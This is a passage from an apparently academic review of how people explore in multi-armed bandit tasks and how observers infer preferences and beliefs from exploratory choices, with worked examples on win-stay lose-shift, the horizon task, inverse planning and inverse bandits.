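The participants still did worse than an exact planner. Their average rewards overlapped considerably with those of simulated players who chose at random. To see whether a few early mistakes were responsible, Steyvers and colleagues calculated what the exact planner would have earned on each trial from the position the participant had reached. These earnings were very close to what it would have earned by playing from the start. The participants therefore probably made many small mistakes rather than one they could not recover from.

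Steyvers and colleagues then asked which of four models best explained each person's choices. For about half, it was *win-stay lose-shift*, the rule in which Robbins's player keeps a coin after heads and switches after tails. The others split fairly evenly between exact planning and a mostly greedy rule based on the counts, and hardly anyone seemed to be guessing.

The exact planner in this comparison could have any Beta prior, which makes it more flexible than it sounds. Suppose two choices remain and the four arms have the following records:

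| Arm | Successes | Failures | When it is the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | The player expects good arms to be at least as common as bad ones |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Her prior lies between these extremes |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | She expects bad arms to be much more common |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | Never |

Someone who seems to explore too much may be planning perfectly with an optimistic prior. We can't tell from a single choice, though 300 choices by the same person give much more evidence.

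The method identified the correct model for at least 98% of simulated players. But each simulated player followed one of the four rules without error, so the simulations do not show how the method would classify a person who used a fifth rule.

### A forgetful learner who looks one step ahead

In *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* (2013), Zhang and Yu analyzed the same 451 people's choices with a different set of models. They compared ordinary Bayesian learning with a forgetful version, in which the learner believes that an arm's success rate may be redrawn from the prior before any trial. They combined each kind of learning with exact planning, the knowledge gradient and *ε-greedy* choice, which explores at random with a fixed probability ε and otherwise takes the arm that looks best. They also tested win-stay lose-shift, which needs no estimates.

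Zhang and Yu fitted the models to 19 of each person's games and measured how much probability the models gave to the choices in the remaining game. The knowledge gradient with forgetful learning predicted those choices best. The fitted chance of a reset was 0.19 per trial, so people behaved as if success rates changed about every five trials, even though the experimenters had told them that the rates were fixed.

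Suppose the diner has the prior and reset probability that Zhang and Yu estimated. After three good meals at a new restaurant, she puts the chance of another good one at 0.68. One bad meal lowers this to 0.45. With the same prior but no forgetting, her estimate would fall only from 0.78 to 0.64. The forgetful diner reacts so strongly to her latest meal that she can look much like someone who follows win-stay lose-shift. This may be one reason the two studies described the same people so differently.

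| Rule | Participants it fits best, in the study by Steyvers and colleagues | Result in the study by Zhang and Yu |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | About half | Worse than the knowledge gradient |
| Mostly greedy choice from counts | About a quarter | Not tested in this form |
| ε-greedy | Not tested | Nearly as good when fitted to each person, with forgetting |
| Knowledge gradient | Not tested | Best, with forgetting |
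| Exact planning | About a quarter | Worse than the knowledge gradient |

Zhang and Yu suggest that the forgetting occurs because people automatically learn in a way that suits a changing world. Poor memory is not an obvious explanation, because the counts were on the screen. If Zhang and Yu are right, part of people's apparent failure to plan is really a false belief about the problem.

The evidence against exact planning is weaker than the ranking makes it appear. To save computing time, Zhang and Yu gave the forgetful exact planner the reset probability they had fitted for the knowledge gradient, instead of fitting a separate value. The knowledge gradient also agreed with a simulated exact planner on more than 90% of trials, so only a small share of choices could distinguish the two.

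Some of the participants' behavior is hard to reconcile with any of these rules. An exact planner in this task always stays with an arm that has just paid out, but people sometimes left. The forgetful knowledge gradient can explain some of these departures, because early in a game it may prefer the second-best arm if there is more to learn from it. However, it does not match how often people stayed. ε-greedy choice predicted people better than the knowledge gradient did on early trials, but worse on later ones. Zhang and Yu suggest that people may discount later rewards, which would make them greedier at the start.

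### Directed and random exploration

In an ordinary bandit game, people learn most about the arms they like, so a little-known arm is often one that gave them poor rewards. If someone chooses it, an observer cannot easily tell whether she wanted information or chose carelessly. Wilson, Geana and colleagues designed the *horizon task* to separate these two explanations (*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, 2014).

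*Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes a task in which a player chooses between two slot machines whose average payouts she doesn't know. The payouts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points. The experimenter dictates the first four choices of every game, and the player then makes either one free choice or six. Researchers mainly study the first free choice, when the player has seen four payouts in both kinds of game and only the number of remaining choices differs.

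In some games, the experimenter makes the player try one machine once and the other three times. *Directed exploration* is how much more often the player then chooses the less familiar machine when six choices remain than when one does. In the other games, the player tries each machine twice, so she knows the same amount about both. *Random exploration* is how much more often she then chooses the machine with the lower average in the longer game than in the shorter one.

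The short game is needed as a baseline because someone who dislikes unfamiliar machines will avoid them in both games. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* notes that comparing the two games controls for such attitudes and for how variable a person's choices are in general.

Wilson and colleagues found both directed and random exploration. They concluded that people can control both their information seeking and the variability of their choices, and use both to explore. An exact planner would also show directed exploration, but it would not explore at random. When it has equal information about both machines, it should choose the one with the higher average, whether one choice remains or six.

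The result is also evidence against the simplest versions of UCB and Thompson sampling, which ignore the number of pulls left and so predict the same first choice in short and long games. To fit people's behavior, a model needs an information bonus and a noise level that both depend on the number of pulls left.

Other laboratories and other versions of the task have given similar results. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* reports both effects again. *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* reports them when participants were trying to minimize losses instead of maximizing gains. It also reports that participants generally preferred the more uncertain option when facing losses.

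There is also some evidence that the two kinds of exploration have different causes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* used magnetic stimulation of a region at the front of the brain and found an effect only on directed exploration. How steeply people discount future rewards is also related to their directed exploration but not their random exploration.

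### How random is random exploration?

Random exploration is variation that a model does not explain, and a better model might explain some of it. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) give the example of a man who avoids his usual restaurant because he has seen a former partner go in. His choice looks random to a researcher who does not know about her.

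Wang and Wilson tested 65 people on a horizon task in which every game appeared twice, several minutes apart, with identical payouts on the four dictated choices. The participants did not know about the repetition. If the payouts fully determined a person's choice, she would choose the same machine both times. If instead she chose the lower machine with probability $p$, independently each time, her two choices would differ with probability

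$$2p(1-p).$$

For $p=0.2$, this is 32%. Participants' choices differed more often than they would if the payouts fully determined them, but less often than they would if the noise were independent. Wang and Wilson estimate that the payouts explain at least 14% of the variability that earlier models treated as noise. At most 86% is truly random, because this estimate also counts the effects of a passing mood or the previous game's result as random. Both parts grew by the same proportion when the horizon was longer.

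These repeated games also provide the clearest evidence that intractability cannot fully explain people's mistakes. When only one choice remains and the player has tried each machine twice, she only has to compare two averages, which requires no planning. Yet participants often chose differently when they played the same game again, so at least one of their two choices was usually wrong. They may have misremembered the payouts, averaged them incorrectly, or not paid attention, and people presumably make the same mistakes when they do have to plan.

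### Bonuses or random draws?

People might respond to uncertainty by adding a bonus to uncertain options, as UCB does, or by making more variable choices, as Thompson sampling does through its random draws. Gershman (2018) tested these two ideas against each other in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*.

Suppose a diner scores restaurants in points and represents her belief about each one by a mean and a standard deviation. One version of the bonus rule adds each restaurant's standard deviation to its mean, then adds random noise to the comparison. In this example, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points.

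| Mean scores | Standard deviations | Chance of choosing A with the bonus rule | With Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equal | A 8, B 2 | 73% | 50% |
| A ahead by 4 | Both 2 | 66% | 92% |
| A ahead by 4 | Both 8 | 66% | 64% |

When the two restaurants have equal means, only the bonus rule favors the less familiar one. When they are equally uncertain, the bonuses cancel, so the amount of uncertainty doesn't change the bonus rule's choices. Under Thompson sampling, greater uncertainty makes the diner less sensitive to the difference between the means. On a graph of her choices against that difference, bonuses shift the curve sideways, and Thompson sampling's random draws flatten it.

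Gershman ran two experiments. In one, participants chose between a machine with variable payouts and a machine that always paid the same amount. In the other, both machines had variable payouts. Uncertainty both shifted and flattened the curve, and a hybrid of the two rules fitted best.

Later studies combined these rules with ε-greedy choice and a bonus for novelty. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* compared models of this kind and concluded that people supplement the demanding strategies with simple ones. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* compared 12 such combinations and reported that young people rely less on the simple strategies as they grow older.

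A hybrid should be expected to fit better than either of the simpler rules, and can never do worse on the data used for fitting, because it contains both as special cases. A fair comparison has to penalize the extra parameters or test the models on choices that were not used for fitting. Even then, a win shows only that the hybrid predicts better than the other models tested, not that a person calculates a bonus and also draws a random sample before deciding.

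### When there are too many options to try

Real choices often involve far more options than these laboratory games. A diner who has 20 evenings in a city with 100 restaurants cannot visit most of them. If each meal is either good or bad and her priors for the restaurants are independent, she would have to consider about $10^{28}$ beliefs to plan exactly. If nearby restaurants tend to be similar, her beliefs about them are correlated, and separate counts of good and bad meals at each restaurant no longer give the right estimates.

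Such correlations also help her, because she learns something from each meal about places where she has not eaten. Wu, Schulz and colleagues, in *Generalization guides human exploration in vast decision-spaces*, studied how people search for rewards when options near each other tend to have similar payoffs. They compared 27 models. The 12 in their main analysis paired four ways of learning with three ways of deciding what to try next.

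The most important contrast was between learning about each option separately, as in the standard bandit, and learning a function that relates an option's position to its reward. Someone who learns about each restaurant separately has no reason to prefer one untried restaurant to another, but someone who learns a function can predict that a restaurant next to a good one will probably be good too. She is also less certain about restaurants farther from those she has tried. Wu and colleagues found that models that learn such a function predicted people's choices better.

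*Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* describes a model of this type in detail. For each option $s$, the learned function gives an expected reward $m(s)$ and an uncertainty $v(s)$. The model combines them into

$$q(s)=m(s)+\beta\,v(s),$$

where $\beta$ is the size of the bonus for uncertainty. It then applies softmax choice to these values. The calculation considers only the next choice, so the model does no planning at all. Most of what makes its search efficient comes from the predictions about untried options.

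People also seem to simplify when the options change over time. Yi, Steyvers and Lee (2009), in *Modeling Human Performance in Restless Bandits with Particle Filters*, had people play bandits whose payoffs changed suddenly or gradually. They modeled the players' beliefs with *particle filters*, which represent a belief as a collection of sampled possibilities, as POMCP does. One filter could approximate the optimal solution for sudden changes, but a simpler and psychologically more plausible one explained most of the differences between people.

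People simplify even in games as small as four arms and 15 trials, so the success of these simplified models does not show that people use them because exact planning is out of reach. In very large problems, researchers usually cannot compute the exact solution either, so they cannot measure precisely how much a participant loses by simplifying.

### Explaining strategies by the cost of thinking

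A model can fit people's choices without explaining why they use one strategy rather than another. *Resource-rational* theories try to predict which strategy people use. They assume that people choose well given the time and effort that thinking takes, so a simple strategy that earns slightly less can be better than a complicated one that earns slightly more. This could apply to small problems too, because a person can't work through 35,876 game states in her head, even though a computer easily can.

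Correa, Griffiths and Daw, in *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, treat a strategy as a set of short computer programs that update a small memory and choose an action. They search for strategies $\pi$ with a high value of

$$\beta V(\pi)+\log p(\pi).$$

Here $V(\pi)$ is the expected total reward, and $p(\pi)$ is a prior probability that is lower for longer programs. The weight $\beta$, which is unrelated to the bonus above, determines how much the reward matters compared with simplicity.

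For a bandit with two arms and 20 pulls, one of the simple strategies Correa and colleagues found is win-stay lose-shift, which needs no record of earlier trials. Longer programs keep a running total for each arm. The most effective one treats a success with one arm or a failure with the other as evidence for the first. Another program counts successes and ignores failures. It does badly if it always picks the arm with more successes, because it never leaves the first arm that succeeds. If it chooses with some randomness, it does slightly better than win-stay lose-shift. They connect this program with evidence that people and rodents learn more from rewards than from their absence.

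Their framework also explains random exploration differently. In the horizon task, the search mainly found a program that adds up the rewards from each machine and applies softmax to the totals. As the totals grow, the choices become less random. With a multiplier of 1, totals of 3 and 2 give the better machine a 73% chance of being chosen, while totals of 12 and 8, in the same ratio, give it a 98% chance. A larger multiplier would make the early choices more reliable too, but raising it by one halves the program's prior probability.

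In a game with one free choice, only a large multiplier can make that choice reliable. In a game with six, the growing totals also help make choices reliable, and a poor first choice affects only a sixth of the average reward. The best compromise is therefore a smaller multiplier in the longer game, which makes the first choice more random, as Wilson and colleagues found in their experiment.

The two explanations give different reasons for the randomness. Wilson and colleagues propose that people use it to explore. In the account by Correa and colleagues, the program earns most when its choices are almost deterministic, and the randomness remains only because removing it would make the program more complex. Both accounts predict more variable first choices in longer games, so that result alone cannot show which is right.

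Correa and colleagues also applied their method to a task in which monkeys chose among three options whose success rates drifted over time. An earlier study had described the monkeys as switching between a state of exploring at random and states of sticking with one option. The search found programs that behave this way, including one that gives up on an option only after three losses in a row.

These matches are with published patterns of behavior. Correa and colleagues tested no new participants and did not fit their programs to individual choices. The predictions also depend on the programming language, since a different set of basic operations would make different strategies simple. In their language, the shortest version of win-stay lose-shift uses a trick with list positions instead of an "if" statement.

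Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, apply the resource-rational idea by limiting the complexity of neural networks that learn to explore through practice on many bandit problems. Correa and colleagues object that such networks are hard to interpret and that their memories change too smoothly to capture some of the abrupt, rule-like strategies that people and animals use.

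An agent can also save effort by learning less. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load*, the agent chooses a learning target that balances usefulness against complexity, then applies a form of Thompson sampling to that target instead of to the best action. For example, the diner with 100 restaurants might look for one that is good enough rather than the best. She would stop exploring once she had nothing more to learn about which restaurant was good enough, even if she still didn't know which was best.

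The length of a program only partly measures the effort of thinking. The Bellman recursion can be written in a few lines, and almost all the effort it requires comes from running it. Correa and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the computing resources needed to run a program, such as memory. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* provides some evidence that these demands matter. It starts from the idea that people may avoid uncertain options when working out what to explore is too demanding. Participants who sometimes avoided uncertainty in this way gathered information more slowly, but they made faster decisions and learned just as well.

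## What must a model assume in order to infer preferences from exploratory choices?

A diner who eats at the same restaurant every week may love its food, believe that the other restaurants are bad, or plan too few evenings ahead for trying a new one to seem worthwhile. An observer who sees only her choices can't tell how much she likes the food without assuming something about her beliefs and planning.

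*Inverse planning* makes these assumptions explicit. The observer starts with a model of how an agent with given preferences and beliefs chooses, calculates how probable the agent's actual choices would be under each combination of preferences and beliefs, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the agent's preferences. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that people understand one another's actions in this way. In computer science, the closely related problem of inferring rewards from behavior is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

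### Reasoning back from choices

Let $\theta$ stand for everything about the agent that affects its choices. In the chapter "Joint inference of biases and preferences I", Evans and colleagues include its utility function $U$, its initial belief $b_0$, its look-ahead $C$, its choice noise $\alpha$, and two parameters for how it discounts delayed rewards. If the observer knows what the agent did and saw at each step, the posterior is

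$$P(\theta\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_{i=0}^{n}P(a_i\mid s_i,b_i,\theta).$$

Here $a_i$ is the agent's action at step $i$, $s_i$ is the part of the state that it can see, and $b_i$ is its belief. The observer computes $b_i$ by starting from $b_0$ and updating it as the agent would. The action probabilities multiply because the belief contains everything in the past that matters for the next choice. The observer can leave out the probabilities of the agent's observations because they depend on the world, not on the agent's preferences.

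The usual formula for each choice is softmax, applied to the value of a whole plan rather than to the next reward alone:

$$P(a\mid b,\theta)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q_\theta(b,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q_\theta(b,a')}}.$$

$Q_\theta(b,a)$ is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and then continues with its plan.

Suppose an agent has one choice left, between chocolate and a gamble that is worth 6 to it on average. The observer thinks it equally likely that the agent values chocolate at 5 or at 8, and assumes $\alpha=1$. An agent with the lower value would take chocolate 27% of the time, and one with the higher value 88%. If the agent takes chocolate, the probability of the higher value rises from 50% to 77%. Choosing chocolate over the same gamble a second time would raise it to 91%.

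Choices alone do not determine the scale or zero point of the utilities. Doubling every utility and halving $\alpha$ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and so does adding the same constant to the reward at every step of a problem with a fixed length. The observer must therefore assume some values in order to infer the others.

### Chocolate or champagne

Evans and colleagues use a two-armed bandit to show how much the planner matters. One arm always gives chocolate, which has an unknown utility $u$. The other gives either champagne every time or nothing every time. The agent values champagne at 20 and nothing at 0, and believes the probability of champagne is 0.3. It has $T$ trials and takes chocolate on the first.

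If the agent takes chocolate on every trial, it gets $uT$. If it tries the other arm first, it gets champagne on all $T$ trials with probability 0.3. Otherwise it gets nothing on the first trial and returns to chocolate for the remaining $T-1$. As long as it prefers champagne to chocolate, trying the other arm is worth

$$0.3\cdot20T+0.7\,(T-1)\,u=6T+0.7\,(T-1)\,u.$$

An agent that plans exactly will therefore take chocolate only if

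$$u\;\ge\;\frac{6T}{0.3T+0.7}.$$

The agent has no reason to take chocolate first and experiment later, because it would then have fewer trials left in which to use what it learned. The bound is the finite-horizon index of the uncertain arm. In it, $6T$ is the expected reward for an agent that gives up on the arm after getting nothing, and $0.3T+0.7$ is that agent's expected number of pulls.

With two trials, an exact planner that takes chocolate must value it at 9.2 or more. With nine trials, the minimum is 15.9, and it approaches 20 as the number of trials grows. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares chocolate's value, $u$, with the other arm's immediate expected reward, so its minimum is 6 however many trials remain. If both agents take chocolate nine times in a row, the observer can conclude that the exact planner likes chocolate almost as much as champagne, but the one-step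 agent may like it less than a third as much as champagne.

The chapter compares two models of such an agent. The first assumes that it plans exactly. The second also allows reward-myopic agents, with look-aheads of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 10 steps, and gives a look-ahead of one step a prior probability of 40%. Both models treat the utility of chocolate as equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 19, or 25, for an average of 10.2. With these priors and no choice noise, one choice of chocolate leads to the following estimates:

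| | Two trials | Nine trials |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility of chocolate, exact planning only | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Average utility of chocolate, both kinds of planner | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| Probability that the agent looks one step ahead, both kinds of planner | 47% | 54% |

Evans and colleagues report the same pattern. As the horizon grows, the model that assumes exact planning infers an increasingly high utility for chocolate, because not exploring becomes a bigger mistake for someone who likes chocolate only moderately. The other model can attribute the same choice to a short look-ahead, so its estimate hardly changes.

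Watching the remaining trials would add nothing in this example. For both kinds of planner, the bound either stays the same or falls as fewer trials remain, so an agent that takes chocolate on the first trial will take it on every later trial.

### Four things besides the preference

Planning is only one of the things the observer has to assume or infer. The chapter itself notes that an agent may also fail to explore because it has low expectations of the unknown option. Altogether, the observer needs to know what the agent believed at the start, how it updates that belief, how far and by what method it plans, and how noisy its choices are. Changing any one of these changes what nine choices of chocolate imply:

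| What the observer assumes | Lowest utility of chocolate |
|---|---|
| A 30% chance of champagne, Bayesian updating, exact planning and no noise | 15.9 |
| The same, but the agent believes the chance of champagne is 10% | 10.0 |
| The same, but the agent thinks one result says nothing about the next | 6.0 |
| The same, but the agent looks one step ahead | 6.0 |
| The same, but the agent's choices are noisy | No strict minimum |

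In the third row, the agent has no reason to experiment because it expects to learn nothing from the result. This is an extreme version of the forgetful learning that Zhang and Yu found in human players. In the last row, an agent with a low utility for chocolate may still choose it by accident, so the observer can only infer that low utilities are less probable.

Different assumptions can also lead to the same bound. The bound is 6 for an agent that plans exactly over nine trials and gives champagne a 4.5% chance, and also for an agent that looks one step ahead and gives it a 30% chance.

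### Random errors and systematic ones

A softmax agent makes errors, but the best action is always the most probable one, and worse errors are less likely. In another chapter, Evans and colleagues describe a hiker who must pass above a steep hill. With softmax noise she may take an inefficient route, but she rarely falls down the hill, because that would be much worse.

Softmax errors are also independent. An agent that chooses the worse of two options is no more likely to do so again when it next faces them with the same belief. It chooses the worse option at most half the time, so the probability of choosing it eight times in a row is at most 1 in 256, however noisy the agent is.

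People often make the same error repeatedly. The chapter gives the example of someone who has ten days to do a task. Doing it lowers his utility by 1 and earns a reward, which shrinks by 0.1 for each day he delays. He does the task on the last possible day, but if it was worth doing, he should have done it at once.

A model that allows only softmax errors can explain his waiting in two ways. He may not care enough about the reward to do the work at all, or he may be choosing almost at random. With two days left, the model in the chapter strongly favors the first explanation and assigns a probability of only 0.005 to him doing the work at the last minute. When he does it anyway, the model has to switch to the second explanation and infers that his choices are extremely noisy and that he values the reward far more than avoiding the work.

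Evans and colleagues compare this with a model that also allows *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the agent divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1+kd$. Suppose $k=2$ and the reward, which arrives the day after the work, is worth 4. Doing the work today is worth $-1+4/3=0.33$ to him, while doing it tomorrow seems worth $-1/3+3.9/5=0.45$, so he waits, expecting to do the work tomorrow. He makes the same comparison each day and keeps waiting until the last possible day, when he does the work.

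With two days left, this second model assigns a probability of about 0.2 to him doing the work at the last minute. The probability is low because he might still not care about the task, or might discount so steeply that he won't do it even then. When he does the work, the model raises its estimate of the reward and barely changes its estimate of the noise.

A diner who never tries the new restaurant because she plans only three evenings ahead makes the same mistake every week. An observer who assumes exact planning with softmax noise must conclude either that she chooses almost at random, although she is perfectly consistent, or that she prefers the old restaurant more strongly than she does.

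Even in simple bandit games, people's errors are not fully independent, as Wang and Wilson's repeated games showed.

### The observer has to plan too

Each factor in the posterior contains $Q_\theta$, the value of an action under the agent's own plan. To calculate $Q_\theta$, the observer has to solve the agent's planning problem, usually once for each combination of preferences, beliefs and planning method it considers.

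The chocolate example has 21 possible utilities and six look-aheads, which makes 126 planning problems, all of them tiny. But SARSOP could not solve most of the benchmark POMDPs described earlier within an hour. Running it for an hour on each of 126 versions of one of those problems would take more than five days, and the values would still be uncertain. Ten unknown parameters, with only five possible values for each, would produce almost ten million versions.

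If exact planning is intractable for the agent, it is also intractable for an observer who models the agent as an exact planner. The observer must approximate too, and a poor approximation can distort the inferred preferences.

An observer watches an agent play the Tiger problem perfectly and, to save time, models the agent's choices with QMDP. At the start, QMDP assigns waiting a value 1 point higher than listening, so with $\alpha=1$ the observer expects the agent to wait almost three times as often as it listens. But the agent always listens at least twice before it opens a door. The observer can explain this only by supposing that the agent dislikes listening less than it does, or even enjoys it.

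### Looking for a food truck

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) built a model called *Bayesian theory of mind*, which is meant to describe how people infer what someone else wants and believes. It uses POMDPs instead of the MDPs in the earlier inverse-planning models they discuss, so the agent can have false beliefs and can go somewhere to find something out.

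In a typical example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck parked nearby. A second parking spot, hidden behind a building, may contain a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch an animation of this judge that he likes Mexican food best and that he probably expected to find the Mexican truck, although it isn't there.

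Suppose the detour costs the student 1 unit whatever he finds, and let $M$ and $K$ be the utilities of Mexican and Korean food. If $p$ is the probability he gives to finding the Mexican truck, and he likes Lebanese food less than Korean, then the detour is worthwhile only if

$$p\,(M-K)>1.$$

Someone who explores an option may strongly want what it might offer but think it unlikely, or want it only mildly but expect to find it. An observer therefore can't estimate the person's preference without also estimating their beliefs.

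Baker and colleagues assume that the student sees everything in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, loses a little utility with each step, and plans near-optimally, with softmax noise. They infer his initial belief and his utilities, restricting the utilities to a grid of possible values. To compute his plans, they used a grid over beliefs in their first experiment and a point-based method in their second. They report that both methods found near-optimal solutions efficiently in these small problems.

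In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 scenarios and rated what the agent wanted and what he had believed. In the second, 176 people saw only the agent's path. They knew how he ranked three food carts and had to infer where the carts were. Baker and colleagues compared the model with three simpler ones, using cross-validated correlations with the participants' average ratings:

| Model | What the agent wants | What he believed | Where the carts are |
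|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian theory of mind | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Rules based only on his movements | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Only the full model does well on all three tasks. If the observer assumes that the agent already knows where the trucks are, it has no good explanation for a detour that ends back at the start. This spoils its inferences about both preferences and beliefs.

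The correlation of 0.91 for preferences is a little less impressive than it looks, because the model mainly gets the differences between seven types of scenario right. These types include going straight to the nearest truck, and checking the far spot and coming back. Participants' ratings of what the agent wanted hardly varied within a type across the 73 scenarios, and the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no correlation with the ratings once Baker and colleagues controlled for type. Baker and colleagues also left out five of the original 78 scenarios because no rational agent would have behaved as the agent did, and a different planner would matter most in those cases.

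The agents in these experiments were animated triangles with no real preferences, so the results show that the model matches people's judgments, not that those judgments are correct. The noise level also came from the participants' ratings, not the agents' movements. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan efficiently when they walk to get food, so assuming they are rational gives the right answer in that case. They add that people may wrongly make the same assumption in areas where others do not plan well.

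The method can also require more computation than the observer can do. The program evaluates every combination of beliefs and desires, which Baker and colleagues say could be intractable in more complex settings. They suggest alternating instead, estimating the desires from the current guess about beliefs and then the beliefs from the new guess about desires.

### A forager with the wrong model

*Inverse rational control* instead explains apparently bad choices by assuming that the agent plans well but may be wrong about how the world works. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, applied it to a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a colored light gives an unreliable hint about whether any is there. The animal can travel between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest.

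The animal knows the task's structure but not the correct numbers. For example, when the first box is empty, food appears with probability 0.15 per step, but the animal believes the probability is 0.20, so it will tend to return to the box too soon. An observer who assumed the animal knew the true rate would probably infer that it minds traveling or pressing the button less than it does.

The observer must therefore infer the animal's beliefs about the rates together with its costs. A grid over all the parameters would be too large to search, so Wu and colleagues use an algorithm that repeatedly improves a single guess. It first uses the current parameters to estimate what the animal believed at each moment. It then adjusts the parameters to make those beliefs and the animal's actions more probable, and repeats both steps. The fit improves each time, but the algorithm may stop at a solution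 that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

Besides its psychological role, softmax makes the probability of each action change gradually with the parameters, which gives the algorithm a slope to follow. An exact planner's choices would jump from one action to another. Wu and colleagues also divide the animal's beliefs into a limited number of levels so that ordinary MDP methods can solve its planning problem. They argue that an animal probably couldn't distinguish 70% confidence from 80%.

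Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse POMDP*, report the results for one simulated forager over 5,000 steps. Costs and rewards are in units of one food reward:

| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that food appears, box 1 | 0.100 | 0.123 |
| Chance that food appears, box 2 | 0.100 | 0.126 |
| Chance that food disappears, box 1 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Chance that food disappears, box 2 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
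| Reward for resting | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Cost of traveling | 0.200 | 0.208 |
| Cost of pressing the button | 0.300 | 0.442 |

Most of the estimates are fairly close, but the estimated cost of pressing the button is 47% too high. Wu and colleagues attribute the differences to limited data and expect more data to reduce them. When they simulated a second animal with the estimated parameters, it behaved much like the first. The errors may partly cancel, since an animal that expects food to appear more often has more reason to press the button, and a higher cost gives it less. Similar behavior is therefore not strong evidence that the observer has estimated the costs correctly.

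This is also the easiest possible test, because the simulated animal fits the method's assumptions exactly. It plans optimally apart from softmax noise, and the experimenter sees everything it sees. The test does not show what the method would infer about an animal that plans only a few steps ahead.

Beliefs can be wrong for reasons other than wrong numbers. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) divide an agent into one rule that turns observations into beliefs and another that turns beliefs into actions. A diner who gives too much weight to her latest meal has a fault in the first rule. If she looks only one evening ahead, the fault is in the second. Jarrett and colleagues reviewed earlier methods and found that the vast majority treat the agent as ideal or nearly so and infer only its utility function. Their framework allows both rules to be imperfect.

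### Watching someone who is still learning

If an agent already knows which arm is best and always pulls it, an observer learns only that the other arms are worse. An agent that is still learning can reveal how much worse they are, because it takes longer to stop pulling an arm that is almost as good as the best.

In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) use this to estimate every arm's average reward from a single sequence of choices, without seeing the rewards. They call this the *inverse bandit* problem. Adding the same amount to every reward would not change the agent's behavior, so they assume the observer knows the best arm's average reward.

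The idea is clearest for an agent that eliminates arms. It pulls all the remaining arms in turn, keeps an average for each, and permanently drops an arm once its average is more than $2C$ below the highest. In the standard version, after $n$ pulls of each arm,

$$C=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}.$$

When the agent drops an arm, the difference between the two averages has just reached $2C$. The observer knows $T$ and can count the pulls, so it can calculate $2C$ and use it to estimate how much worse the dropped arm is than the best. With a horizon of 10,000, the estimate is about 0.43 for an arm dropped after 400 pulls and about 0.21 for one dropped after 1,600.

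A similar calculation works for UCB. The agent switches between two arms when their upper bounds are nearly equal, so the difference in their averages must roughly equal the difference in their bonuses. Suppose that at one of its last switches away from an arm, the agent has pulled that arm 100 times and the best arm 5,000 times. The same formula gives bonuses of 0.43 and 0.06, so the arm is about 0.37 worse than the best one.

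Guo and colleagues prove that if the agent pulls an arm $n$ times on average, with $n$ at least 1, even the best estimator has an average error of at least $1/(16\sqrt n)$ on some problems. Their estimators come within a logarithmic factor of this limit, so they are almost as accurate as an observer who could see the rewards.

An agent that learns efficiently is harder to learn from, because it pulls the bad arms less and less often. The number of times it pulls a bad arm grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, so the lower bound on the observer's error falls slowly. To halve that bound, the logarithm has to become four times as large, which means going from a thousand total pulls to a trillion. An agent that explores more gives the observer better information but incurs higher regret.

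These inferences depend on knowing the agent's exploration rule. If the agent uses Jacko's constant of 0.18 in its UCB bonus and the observer assumes the usual 2, the estimated differences between arms will all be about 3.3 times too large. The observer can still tell that one arm is twice as far behind the best as another, because every difference is off by the same factor.

Some rules make even these ratios impossible to recover. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that pulls arms at random for about $T^{2/3}$ of its $T$ rounds (10,000 out of a million), then settles on the one with the best average reward. The agent has low regret, but the length of its exploration doesn't depend on the rewards, so an observer can infer which arm it thinks is best but not how much the arms differ.

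They also show that an observer who doesn't know the rule can't work out how much worse an arm is just by counting pulls. An efficient agent pulls an arm that is worse by $\Delta$ about $(\ln T)/\Delta^2$ times, but this relationship includes a constant that can differ between arms. An estimate of $\Delta$ from the count therefore has an error that does not shrink however long the observer watches.

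Guo and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents, including one that chose among ways of charging a battery. They note that people are known to choose at random, but leave agents that do this to later work. They also mention *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), by Chan, Hadfield-Menell, Srinivasa and Dragan, but say it deals with imitation and assistance rather than estimating rewards from a single sequence of choices.

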